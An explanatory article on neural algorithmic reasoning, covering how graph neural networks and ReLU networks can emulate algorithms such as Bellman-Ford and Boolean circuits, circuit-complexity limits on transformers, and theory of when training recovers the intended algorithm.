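# Neural algorithmic reasoning and what it shows about discrete computation in neural networks

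## Algorithms, Boolean circuits and networks trained to execute them

Neural algorithmic reasoning (NAR) is a research programme in machine learning that trains neural networks to execute known algorithms, usually one step at a time. Most of the algorithms come from undergraduate textbooks, such as shortest-path search, sorting, string matching and the evaluation of logic circuits. NAR researchers want a component they can place inside larger systems that take in messy data, not a replacement for ordinary programs, which will always run these algorithms at least as well. The networks also interest people who work on interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. Because the intended algorithm is known before training starts, they can compare it with what the network computes and check whether the network reaches correct answers some other way.

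### One function, many algorithms

A mathematical function fixes which output goes with each input, and an algorithm is a procedure for getting from the input to the output. Sorting is a function that maps the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and many algorithms compute it. Insertion sort works from left to right and moves each element into its place among those before it, so the list becomes 2, 5, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 4, 5, 3, 1, then 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and finally 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Merge sort, in its simplest form, treats every element as a sorted list of length one and repeatedly merges neighbouring lists in pairs, so the same input becomes 2, 5, 3, 4, 1, then 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and finally 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. In the worst case, the number of comparisons grows with n² for insertion sort but only with n log n for merge sort, where n is the length of the list. A third method is to look up the input in a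 table that lists every possible five-digit list next to its sorted version. This method doesn't compare elements with each other, yet it computes the same function on lists of five digits.

These methods have the same inputs and outputs, so only their intermediate states can distinguish them, and not every intermediate state does. On this input, both insertion sort and merge sort pass through 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, so observing that state alone would not show which one was running. Observing a state such as 2, 5, 3, 4, 1, which merge sort produces here and insertion sort never does, would rule out insertion sort.

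### Boolean circuits

A Boolean circuit describes a procedure for computing output bits from input bits as a loop-free network of logic gates. Each gate takes one or more bits and returns one bit. AND returns 1 if all its inputs are 1, OR returns 1 if at least one of them is, and NOT turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output, which is also the number of rounds the computation takes if every gate acts as soon as its inputs are ready.

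Even circuits of four or five gates can compute the same function by different procedures. For example, the "exclusive or" of two bits x and y equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The circuit (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y) computes it with four gates at depth three, and (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x) computes it with five gates at the same depth. When both inputs are 1, both circuits output 0, but two intermediate gates in the first circuit output 1, while every gate in the second outputs 0.

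A single circuit accepts a fixed number of bits, so an algorithm that works for inputs of every length corresponds to a family of circuits, one for each length. Any algorithm whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the input length has such a family whose size also grows polynomially, and for this reason a proof that some type of neural network can imitate arbitrary circuits covers a great many algorithms at once. There is a gap to bridge in such a proof. Every wire in a Boolean circuit carries exactly 0 or 1, while a neuron outputs a real number, perhaps 0.93 where the circuit has a 1, and something has to stop small errors from growing as one layer feeds the next. (Interpretability papers also use the word "circuit" for a set of neurons and connections inside a trained network that is said to produce a behaviour. "Subnetwork" is a safer name for that, as it need not contain anything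 resembling a logic gate.)

### Message passing and the Bellman-Ford algorithm

A neural network is a composition of simple functions on vectors of real numbers. The functions contain adjustable numbers called weights, which training changes in many small steps to reduce the error on examples. Most work in NAR uses graph neural networks (GNNs), which operate on graphs, or sets of nodes joined by edges. In a road map, for example, the junctions are nodes and the roads between them are edges. A GNN keeps a vector for each node and updates it using the vectors of neighbouring nodes.

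One round of updating, known as message passing, goes as follows. For each neighbour u of a node v, the network computes a message from u's vector and the features of the edge between them. It combines all the messages arriving at v with an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum, a mean, a maximum or a minimum. From the combined message and v's old vector it then computes v's new vector. In symbols, with h(v) for the vector at v and e(u,v) for the features of the edge,

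h_new(v) = U( h(v), ⊕ M( h(u), e(u,v) ) ),

where ⊕ stands for the combining operation, taken over all neighbours u of v. M and U are usually small neural networks themselves. They are the same at every node, and so the same weights will run on a graph of six nodes or of six hundred.

The standard example in the field is the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds the length of the shortest path from a source node s to every other node. Each node holds a number d(v), its best distance so far. At the start d(s) is 0 and every other distance is infinite. At each step, every node looks at what it would cost to arrive through each of its neighbours:

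d(v) = min over neighbours u of d(u) + w(u,v),

where w(u,v) is the length of the edge, and where each node also keeps its own value if that is smaller. Suppose there are three nodes s, a and b, with an edge of length 2 between s and a, one of length 5 between s and b, and one of length 1 between a and b.

| Step | d(s) | d(a) | d(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

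After one step b holds 5, because information from s has only had time to travel along the direct edge. After two steps it holds 3, which is a's distance of 2 plus the edge of length 1. A third step changes nothing. In general, after k steps each node holds the length of the shortest path that uses at most k edges. The method fails without the clause about each node keeping its own value. Without it, s would lose its 0 at the first step, and at the second step a would go from the correct 2 to 6, by way of b.

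Other procedures also give 3. One could list every route from s to b and pick the shortest, without b ever having to hold a 5. Dijkstra's algorithm, which repeatedly finishes the nearest unfinished node and updates only that node's neighbours, goes through the same three rows as Bellman-Ford on this graph. Telling the two apart requires a larger graph, where Bellman-Ford updates the neighbours of several nodes at once.

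Message passing that combines messages by taking their minimum matches the Bellman-Ford update part by part. The vector at node v corresponds to d(v). The message function M has to add the edge length to the neighbour's distance, the minimum selects the smallest of these sums, and U has to return the smaller of that sum and the old value. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) use such a network, with two rounds of message passing for two steps of the algorithm. They represent infinity as 1,000, which is safe as long as every path is shorter than that. Because the minimum is part of the architecture, the network only has to learn a simple addition and comparison. Algorithmic alignment is the field's term for this kind of match between the parts of a network and the subroutines of an algorithm. It is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.

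The match does not determine what a trained network will do. A GNN typically stores dozens of numbers at each node, while Bellman-Ford stores one, and nothing in the architecture requires any of the GNN's numbers to be the distance.

### The programme of 2021

In *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, Google DeepMind researcher Petar Veličković recalls an anonymous reviewer who praised one of his papers but added, "I am just not sure that this research should even exist." Veličković grants that the reviewer had a point, since no network will execute an algorithm better than the algorithm itself. The position paper that gave the field its name offers an answer to this objection.

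*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Veličković and Blundell, 2021) contrasts algorithms with neural networks. An algorithm guarantees that if its input meets a precondition, its output will meet a postcondition. Given a finite list of integers of any length, for example, a sorting algorithm returns the same integers in ascending order. A neural network offers no such guarantee, even for all lists of one length, and tests can show only that it works on particular instances. However, the algorithm is inflexible because it accepts only inputs that meet its precondition, which real-world data seldom does. The paper's example is a 1955 study of railway bottlenecks by Harris and Ross, who had to reduce everything about a stretch of track to one number, its capacity, before any algorithm could run. They described estimating that number as largely a matter of judgment and experience.

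The obvious remedy is to train a network to predict the capacities, or the travel times, from raw data and hand them to the ordinary algorithm. Veličković and Blundell object that this keeps the weak point where it was. The rich data still has to pass through one number per edge, and the algorithm then treats those numbers as free of error. They call this the algorithmic bottleneck. Their own proposal replaces the algorithm too with a neural network, so that vectors rather than single numbers flow through the whole system. The blueprint has three parts:

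1. Train an encoder f, a processor P and a decoder g on artificial inputs x, so that g(P(f(x))) comes close to A(x), the output of the chosen algorithm A. The encoder turns the input into vectors, the processor does the work of the algorithm on those vectors, and the decoder turns the result back into an answer.
2. Set up a new encoder and a new decoder, the encoder for raw data such as live traffic reports and the decoder for whatever output the real task requires.
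3. Train the new encoder and decoder on the real task while keeping the weights of P frozen.

The processor is usually a GNN applied repeatedly, with each pass meant to correspond to one step of the algorithm. A conventional network with a fixed number of distinct layers can perform only as many steps as it has layers, whereas a repeated processor can take more steps on a larger input. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) describes essentially this design as today's standard, with recorded intermediate states of the algorithm, called hints, as additional training targets. Hints are meant to steer training towards the algorithm's rule for getting from one state to the next, and away from mapping the input directly to the answer. Dividing the model into parts makes poor performance hard to diagnose. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary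 Reconstruction* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether the processor is at fault or the encoder has given it too little information.

The blueprint has had some success. Deac et al. (2021), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners Are Implicit Planners*, applied it to value iteration, an algorithm that computes the best action in every situation when the rules of the environment are known. They reported that their agents learned from less data than comparable ones in seven settings, including navigation and Atari games. In The Gradient, Veličković describes a processor that had learned maximum-flow and minimum-cut algorithms on small artificial graphs and then helped classify blood vessels in a mouse brain, on a graph 180,000 times larger. By then he treated freezing the processor as optional. These results are about usefulness, and pre-training on a flow algorithm may well help with blood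 vessels even if what the processor learned is only loosely related to that algorithm. The original argument for the blueprint depends on more than usefulness, because the frozen processor is supposed to bring the algorithm's good behaviour to inputs on which nobody can run the algorithm as a check.

Veličković and Blundell built on about seven years of attempts to teach networks procedures. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, trained a network with an external memory on examples of copying and sorting. They watched where it read and wrote during copying and summarised the procedure in pseudocode: write each item to the next location, return to the start, and read the items out in order. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained a network that applies the same local update across a grid of vectors, with more rounds for longer inputs.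 It learned binary addition and multiplication from numbers of up to 20 bits, and the best models made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 2,000 bits.

Both of these learned from inputs and final answers only. In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) added the algorithm's intermediate steps as training targets. They trained GNNs on 20-node graphs to run Bellman-Ford alongside breadth-first search, which finds the nodes reachable from a source. They then tested how often the networks predicted the right predecessor, the node from which the shortest path arrives, on 100-node graphs. At the last step, a network that combined messages with a maximum was right 89% of the time, against 44% with a mean and 37% with a sum. (Bellman-Ford takes a minimum, which a network can compute with a maximum by flipping the signs of the numbers.) The network with a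 maximum was right 79% of the time when trained without the intermediate targets.

### Three claims about a network and an algorithm

In papers, the statement that a network "learns" or "implements" an algorithm may mean any of three things, each of which requires different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a network of this kind can represent the algorithm, meaning that some setting of its weights would carry it out. Researchers call the study of such questions expressivity. For Bellman-Ford the proof takes one line: let M add, let ⊕ be the minimum, and let U return the smaller of its two inputs. This proves that suitable weights exist for this type of network, but not that training will find them. In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues criticize existing work in NAR for being either mostly experimental, without formal guarantees, or concerned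 only with expressivity.

Another claim is that the network, with its actual weights, gives the algorithm's outputs. The evidence for this is a test, which covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, trained Neural GPUs that added long random numbers with no wrong digits more than 99% of the time. But the same networks usually failed when a binary sum required a carry across more than about 20 places. Random tests had not exposed this failure because a carry of k places occurs with probability 2 to the power −k, which is about one in a million for 20 places. Adding long carries to the training data, where the numbers had 20 digits, did not solve the problem. The networks then handled carries of 20 places but still failed at 30. Some multiplication models gave 4 for 2 × 2 but a long string of wrong digits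 when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it, a mistake that no one following the schoolbook procedure would make.

The strongest claim is that this network carries out the algorithm's steps. The degree to which it does so is usually called faithfulness, and a way of getting right answers without the intended steps is called a shortcut. Veličković has not always held to one standard. In an essay in The Gradient, he suggests that a system which can produce the outputs of a computation has arguably "captured" it, but in 2019 he and his colleagues had warned that accuracy at the last step gives "no indication of faithfulness to the original algorithm". They mention networks that take a shortcut in breadth-first search by immediately marking every node as reachable, which is the correct final answer on a connected graph. The 2019 warning seems right, as the sorting example shows.

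A network that carried out the steps exactly would also give the right outputs, and its weights would prove that the algorithm can be represented. But neither right outputs nor a proof that the algorithm can be represented shows that a trained network carries out the steps. Both implications also weaken when execution is only approximate, as it generally is with real-valued vectors. In the 2019 experiments, the average squared error in the best network's distances rose from 0.005 on 20-node graphs to 0.238 on 100-node graphs. A network could in principle follow Bellman-Ford's steps closely and still output the wrong predecessors because errors had built up in its distances, so a poor score does not rule out the right procedure. For the graph with nodes s, a and b, carrying out Bellman-Ford means that some quantity inside the network represents b's distance, that this quantity is about 5 after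 one step and about 3 after two, and that it becomes 3 because the quantity representing a's distance was 2.

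## Proofs that a network can emulate any circuit

Proving that suitable weights exist takes one line for Bellman-Ford and a little more work for Boolean circuits. For a circuit, one builds each kind of gate from a few neurons and connects these groups of neurons the way the circuit connects its gates. Researchers use the term neural compilation for setting a network's weights directly from a program, without training. The construction is easy to check by hand, and checking it shows where it relies on exact arithmetic.

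### Logic gates from ReLU units

Most of these proofs use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies ReLU to the total. For bits x and y, NOT x is 1 − x, and the two-input gates below depend only on x + y, which is 0, 1 or 2.

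| x | y | AND: ReLU(x+y−1) | OR: 1 − ReLU(1−x−y) | XOR: ReLU(x+y) − 2 ReLU(x+y−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

A half adder adds two bits, using XOR (exclusive or) for the digit and AND for the carry, so 1 + 1 gives digit 0 and carry 1, or 10 in binary. Two ReLU units are enough to compute both. The carry is ReLU(x+y−1), and the digit is ReLU(x+y) minus twice the carry. In a longer sum, each column also receives a carry from the column to its right, so it uses two half adders and an OR to add the three bits. A chain of these columns can add numbers of any length fixed in advance. A network built this way for 100-digit numbers needs no training and gets every carry right, unlike the Neural GPUs that Price and colleagues trained.

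Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that a polynomial-time procedure turns any Boolean circuit into a ReLU network that computes the same function. An AND gate with n inputs becomes a single unit that adds the inputs and subtracts n − 1. They rewrite OR gates using NOT and AND. A standard network passes values only from one layer to the next, so when a gate needs a value from several layers back, they insert units that copy it forward. They give weight 0 to connections that the circuit lacks.

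The compiled network computes the circuit's intermediate values as well as its outputs, so the two XOR circuits from the previous section compile to networks whose intermediate values differ just as the circuits' do.

### What the assumption of exact bits is worth

All of this holds when every input is exactly 0 or 1. Suppose instead that a four-layer tree of AND gates receives 0.9 on all sixteen inputs, where it should receive 1. The first layer returns 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. The second returns 0.6 and the third 0.2. The fourth returns 0, because 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 is negative, but the correct answer is 1.

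The error doubles at every layer, from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, until it reaches 1. To keep the output of a ten-layer tree above 0.5, every input would have to be within about 0.0005 of 1. Inexact weights also cause errors that grow with depth. If the inputs are exactly 1 but the weights are 0.95 instead of 1, successive layers output 0.9, 0.71, about 0.35 and 0.

Someone constructing a network can keep its bits exact by adding two units after each AND gate to compute ReLU(2z − 0.5) − ReLU(2z − 1.5). This function sends everything below 0.25 to 0 and everything above 0.75 to 1, so it turns 0.8 back into 1 before the next layer can double the error. Digital electronics works for much the same reason, since each gate pulls its output voltage back towards one of two levels. Training isn't guaranteed to produce these correcting units, and a trained network without them might follow a circuit's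 steps correctly for three layers and fail at the fourth.

### Reasoning defined as circuit emulation

Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025) use gate-by-gate replacement in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, which defines reasoning as circuit emulation. The choice of gates determines the type of reasoning. AND, OR and NOT gates represent logic, while gates that add and take minimums represent dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the solutions of smaller problems, as Bellman-Ford does. Under this definition, a network must emulate each gate in the circuit, not just produce the circuit's final output.

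In their main theorem, they take a circuit built from gates on a long list, replace every gate with a small ReLU network, and keep the wiring. The emulation is exact, assuming a digital computer that stores every number with a fixed number of binary digits and allows the weights slightly more precision than the inputs and outputs. The decaying AND gates do not contradict this, because the logic gates in the theorem receive only exact bits.

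The list includes the network size each operation needs. For single bits, NOT needs three parameters (an input weight, a bias and an output weight), AND needs four, OR six and XOR eight. Finding the maximum of n numbers takes 16n parameters and about log₂ n layers, since the network compares the numbers in pairs. Multiplying two B-bit numbers takes up to B² layers. Checking that a condition holds for every setting of B bits takes a far larger network, because it checks all 2^B settings in parallel. At 30 bits, that means about a billion copies of the network that checks the condition.

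These network sizes are upper bounds, and some are loose. The listed network for a majority vote among 101 bits has 565 layers. But a majority vote is a threshold gate, which outputs 1 when at least t of its inputs are 1, and *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) points out that such a gate needs only a fixed number of ReLU units. If s is the number of inputs equal to 1, then ReLU(s − t + 1) − ReLU(s − t) computes the gate. The list also gives the wrong formula for "x implies y". ReLU(1 − x − y) computes NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0, and the correct formula is 1 − ReLU(x − y). The theorem still holds because NOT and OR can express implication.

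Shortest paths suit this method well. One can find the distances between all pairs of k nodes by considering each node in turn as a possible stopover and keeping the shorter of the old route and the new one. This takes on the order of k³ additions and minimums. A ReLU network computes a minimum exactly, as min(x, y) = y − ReLU(y − x). In the three-node graph of the previous section, the direct route to b has length 5 and the detour has length 3, so the minimum is 5 − ReLU(5 − 3) = 3. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that some ReLU network with a number of parameters proportional to k³ computes all the distances. The same network works for every graph with k nodes, but a graph with k + 1 nodes requires another network, whereas a GNN uses the same weights on both.

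They also emulate Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, which read and write symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. For a machine that runs for at most T steps, they describe a network that takes an input and a step number t and returns the machine's state at step t. The network's size grows roughly as T². They call this an "explicit chain-of-thought" in the theorem's heading, and every state the network returns is correct. However, the network contains a separate circuit for each value of t, runs them all, and selects the result for the requested step. It therefore doesn't use the state it returns for step 5 to compute the state for step 6, even though both are correct.

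### Arbitrary functions and lookup tables

For functions that have no convenient algorithm, Kratsios and colleagues give a general bound. Any function from B bits to one bit can be computed by a ReLU network with about 5 · 2^B parameters, ignoring a correction that matters less as B grows. The proof starts from the classical result that about 2^B/B gates suffice for any such function, and allots 5B parameters to each gate. This is more than needed, because 5B is the count for a gate that works on B pairs of bits at once, while these gates take only one or two bits and need three to six parameters each. At six parameters per gate, the total is about 6 · 2^B/B. For 20 input bits, that is roughly 315,000 parameters, compared with 5.2 million under the published bound.

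The paper calls its bound nearly optimal and cites a lower limit of order 2^B gates, which cannot be right if the circuits in its own proof have only about 2^B/B. A counting argument gives the correct limit. There are 2 to the power 2^B different functions of B bits, so specifying one takes 2^B bits on average. Describing a circuit with s gates takes about 2s log₂ s bits, because the description must list each gate's two inputs. So s must be at least of order 2^B/B for most functions. For 100 input bits, most functions need more than 10²⁷ gates, and a network built by replacing those gates would be at least as large.

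This limits the paper's conclusion that "no reasoning task lies beyond the reach of neural networks". If networks can be any size, one exists for every function on inputs of fixed size, but for almost every function it would be too large to build. The theorem is most informative about functions with small circuits, because it guarantees that small networks can compute them too.

The paper's second theorem shows the difficulty with "reasoning" more clearly. It covers every function on a digital computer, including those with no known circuit. The network has a detector for each possible input, which returns 1 on that input and 0 on all others. The last layer multiplies each detector's output by the stored answer for that input and adds up the results. All the layers before the last are the same for every function, so changing the stored answers is enough to turn a network that adds into one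 that returns random digits.

This is the lookup table from the sorting example, written as a neural network. It always gives the right output and satisfies the theorem, so computing the right function is not enough to distinguish reasoning from lookup. The paper's definition does distinguish them, but only once someone specifies which circuit the network should emulate, because the table also emulates a circuit, the one that performs the lookup.

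A network's size can rule out some kinds of lookup. A table for adding two 32-bit numbers needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ detectors, while the adder built from half adders needs 32 columns with a handful of units in each. A network with a few thousand parameters that added every pair of 32-bit numbers correctly could not be storing the answers one by one. It could still be using any of several compact methods, such as carrying column by column or working out the carries for whole blocks of columns at once. No test can cover 10¹⁹ inputs, so showing that the network is right on all of them would require a proof.

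Kratsios and colleagues also suggest that their theorem provides a basic form of interpretability, because the constructed network carries out a traceable sequence of operations. This is correct for constructed networks, since whoever built the network knows which neuron stands for which gate. A trained network comes without that mapping, and a ReLU network can implement the same circuit with many different sets of weights, which makes the mapping harder to recover. For example, if all of a neuron's incoming weights and its bias are multiplied by 7 and its outgoing weights are divided by 7, the network computes exactly the same function, but the neuron now outputs 7 where it used to output 1.

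Some natural questions about a network remain hard even when we know which circuit it emulates. Barceló and colleagues study one of them, which is whether changing at most k input bits would change the network's output. Suppose a circuit has one input bit for each node of a graph and outputs 1 when every edge has at least one end whose bit is 1. Starting from all zeros, at most k changes can flip the output exactly when some set of at most k nodes touches every edge. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-complete, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Because ReLU networks can emulate the circuit, the question is just as hard for them, though it is easy for a single neuron. The hardness concerns what the network would do on many other inputs, since tracing one input through a compiled network is straightforward.

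### Circuits that compute with real numbers

The exactness of the 2025 theorem depends on there being only finitely many possible inputs. Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, call that earlier framework "intrinsically finite-state" and replace it with one for real numbers. In the new theorem, a circuit of gates such as addition, multiplication, maximum and square root computes a function to within an error ε on inputs between −1 and 1. The theorem then gives a network that computes the function to within 2ε, with bounds on its depth, width and number of parameters. It applies to networks with at least one activation function that is not made of straight pieces, which includes the smooth functions in many modern architectures. (The activation function is what a neuron applies to its weighted sum, as ReLU is in the examples above.)

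When the circuit only adds and multiplies, the network is not much deeper than the circuit. If the circuit also takes maximums, the general bound on the network's depth includes a factor of k^Δ, where Δ is the circuit's depth and k is the largest number of inputs to a gate. With two-input gates and a circuit depth of 30, that factor exceeds a billion. The paper describes such factors as part of a generic worst case, and networks for particular algorithms can be much shallower.

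For shortest paths, knowing the algorithm makes an enormous difference to the network size one can prove sufficient. The paper compiles the Bellman-Ford recursion into a network that approximates the distance between two nodes of a k-node graph. The number of parameters grows as k⁴ times some logarithmic factors, and the required accuracy affects only those factors. A bound based only on how fast the function can change would suggest a size of around (1/ε) to the power of half the number of edges, where ε is the error. For ten nodes, 45 edges and an error of 0.01, that is 10⁴⁵ before constants. The compiled network's guarantee covers the distance but not the route. If two routes differ in length by less than the error, the network's output can't reliably show which is shorter.

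Kratsios and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not account for the precision of the parameters, the sensitivity of the calculation to small errors, memory traffic or training time. The first two caused the problem with the AND gates. They also warn that the general theorem does not automatically apply to GNNs, because the constraints on their weights make them a restricted class.

Another of the paper's theorems supports a more modest conclusion than the 2025 one. A very broad class of feedforward networks (those without loops) can approximate every continuous function as long as at least one activation function is not a straight line. Nearly every architecture in use meets this condition. The paper therefore treats approximation power as a baseline and recommends comparing architectures by other properties, such as their stability and how well they train. By the same reasoning,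 the ability to represent Bellman-Ford hardly distinguishes one large network from another.

### What a transformer can do in a single pass

Theorems about what networks can do allow a new, larger network for each circuit. Fixing the architecture limits what a network can compute, and researchers have worked out these limits most fully for transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer receives a sequence of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position gathers information from others through a weighted average called attention.

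The relevant class of problems is TC⁰, which contains the functions that threshold gates can compute in circuits whose size grows polynomially with the length of the input and whose depth stays constant. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that such circuits can simulate any transformer that stores its internal numbers in O(log n) bits, where n is the input length. For a transformer with d layers, the circuit has depth 3 + (9 + 2a)d, where a is the depth needed to add up a list of numbers. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) restates the limit in logic by showing that one fixed sentence, with quantifiers such as "for most positions", can express everything such a transformer computes. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone uses in practice, so coarse rounding does not explain the limit.

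The bound rules out a problem only if the problem lies outside TC⁰, which is difficult to prove. As *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) notes, any such proof for the version of TC⁰ in these theorems would immediately yield a limitation on transformers. The usual candidates come from NC¹, the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in a depth proportional to log n. One is tracking the order of five cups through n shuffles. Complexity theorists widely believe that TC⁰ does not contain all of NC¹, but this was unproved in January 2026, according to *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026). In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* still said that strong lower bounds were unknown even for threshold circuits of depth three. Such statements currently need dates because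 in November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls the algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question. That proof concerns circuits that add and multiply, and whether TC⁰ contains NC¹ is a different question.

The problem of computing a Boolean circuit's output from a description of the circuit and its input bits is probably outside TC⁰. If TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, as most researchers expect, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem in one pass for circuits of every size. This is compatible with the theorem that a network can emulate any circuit, because the theorem's construction uses a deeper network for a deeper circuit, while the transformer uses the same layers for all circuits.

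*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves a converse to the upper bound by showing that a transformer of logarithmic precision can simulate any TC⁰ circuit if enough blank tokens are added to the input. Each gate gets its own position, and the position codes carry the circuit's wiring. The transformer uses attention to average the values of a gate's inputs, then compares that average with the gate's threshold. Because all the blank tokens go through the same layers at the same time, they add width for parallel computation but no depth.

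Writing intermediate steps adds depth, because each token a language model writes becomes part of the input to its next pass. A model evaluating a circuit could write down the value of each gate in turn. Each pass would only have to find one or two earlier values and apply one gate to them, which takes at most a few layers. The number of sequential steps then grows with the length of the text. Every polynomial-time algorithm has circuits of polynomial size, so polynomially many written steps are enough to run any of them, provided the model can tell which gate comes next. This again shows only what a model with suitable weights could do. A trained model may write correct steps but reach its answer by another route, much like the Turing-machine network with its separate circuit for every step.

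### From growing inputs to one finite model

TC⁰ and NC¹ describe how resources grow as inputs become longer without limit, while any actual model has a fixed number of layers and a maximum input length. Every function on inputs up to a maximum length lies in TC⁰, because a single lookup table can store all the answers. So a TC⁰ bound never shows that a particular model will fail on inputs of, say, 1,000 tokens. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a fixed design will fail on some NC¹ problem at some length, but the bound doesn't specify that length.

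In the cup problem, that length may be very large. One can merge neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, so a million shuffles take 20 rounds of merging. A transformer with 80 layers has enough depth for 20 rounds, so the asymptotic limit gives no reason to expect failure at a million shuffles, though the transformer may not learn this method. Existence theorems that state a bound only up to an unspecified constant are equally uninformative about particular sizes. "Proportional to k³" could mean 10k³ parameters or a million times k³.

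Counting a finite model's layers can rule out a proposed procedure without inspecting the weights, because each layer can carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence. Suppose an 80-layer transformer gave correct outputs, in one pass, for circuits 10,000 gates deep. If each layer could evaluate at most ten gates in sequence, working gate by gate would get the model through only 800 levels, so it would have to be using another method. Similarly, a GNN that finds the right distances in fewer rounds of message passing than there are edges on the shortest path can't be using Bellman-Ford, which would not have carried the information that far. However, counting layers can't show that a network with enough of them for a procedure actually follows it.

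## Proofs about when training finds the algorithm

Many weight settings can fit the same training examples, so a proof that suitable weights exist does not show which ones training will reach. *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared GNNs with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which take the whole input as one long vector, and with Deep Sets, which process each object separately and add up the results. All three can approximate any continuous function of a limited number of objects, provided that the order of the objects doesn't matter, so expressivity could not explain why they performed differently. When the task was to find the difference in value between the most and least valuable of 25 treasures, Deep Sets got 96% of new examples right and the MLP only 9%, although both fitted their training data perfectly. Sorting the treasures by value beforehand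 raised the MLP to 100%, since it then only had to subtract the first value from the last.

### Algorithmic alignment

Xu and colleagues explain such differences by algorithmic alignment, for which they give a numerical definition. Suppose a network has n modules, and an algorithm splits into functions f₁ to fₙ such that putting each fᵢ in place of module i makes the network compute the algorithm's answer. Let C(fᵢ, ε, δ) be the number of examples that module i needs in order to learn fᵢ with an error below ε on at least a fraction 1 − δ of new inputs. The network aligns with the algorithm to degree M if

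n · maxᵢ C(fᵢ, ε, δ) ≤ M.

A small M means every step is easy to learn. In Bellman-Ford, a GNN already has the loops over rounds and nodes built in, so its modules only have to learn how one node updates its distance. An MLP given the whole graph as a vector would have to learn the loops as well. Xu and colleagues also analyze a simpler task, adding up the squared differences between all pairs of ℓ objects. Their upper bound on the number of examples needed is about ℓ² times larger for the MLP than for the GNN, because the MLP has to learn the same two-input function once per pair. Since these are only upper bounds, they make it plausible that the MLP needs more data but do not prove it.

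Their main theorem states that a network aligned to degree M can learn the algorithm from M examples, with ε and δ growing only by constant factors. The proof assumes that the modules train one after another, each taking the outputs of the trained modules before it as inputs and the correct functions' results as labels. It also assumes that a small change in the training inputs changes the learned function by at most L₀ times as much, and that a learned function's output changes at most L₁ times as much as its input. If the error after one module is e, the error after the next is at most (L₀ + L₁)e + ε. With both constants equal to 1, the bound is 3ε after two modules, 7ε after three and 1,023ε after ten. The theorem treats the number of modules as fixed, so its constant factors include this growth.

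The theorem relies heavily on labels for individual modules, which give the correct result of every step. It therefore covers how many examples a network needs when it is taught the steps, but not whether it would discover them from final answers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are missing in practice. Hints provide something similar in NAR, though standard training adjusts all the modules at once. The theorem also assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so it does not cover length generalisation.

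Xu and colleagues trained networks on final answers alone. One task was a game in which a player must defeat a given monster with the least total effort by fighting weaker ones on the way, which amounts to finding a shortest path with unknown edge lengths. Bellman-Ford would need seven rounds for the longest routes. A GNN with seven rounds got 95% right, and one with four rounds got 94%. Four rounds are too few for Bellman-Ford on the longer routes, so the smaller network must have used some other method there. Xu and colleagues point out that searching forwards from the start and backwards from the target, then joining the two halves, takes half as many rounds and also aligns with a GNN. That is a reasonable guess at what the network did, but they measured only its answers, and good alignment with both algorithms doesn't show which one a network uses.

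### GNNs as dynamic programmers

In a dynamic programme such as Bellman-Ford, the answer to subproblem i at step k comes from the answers to all subproblems at step k − 1:

Answer[k][i] = Update( Answer[k−1][j] for all j ).

A round of message passing has the same form if each node stands for a subproblem and its vector holds the current answer. Xu and colleagues therefore expect GNNs to learn any dynamic programme with a simple update, such as a sum or a minimum. In *Graph Neural Networks Are Dynamic Programmers* (2022), Dudzik and Veličković used category theory to extend this correspondence well beyond Bellman-Ford. *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) mentions work on aligning GNNs with parallel algorithms, which may be easier for them to learn.

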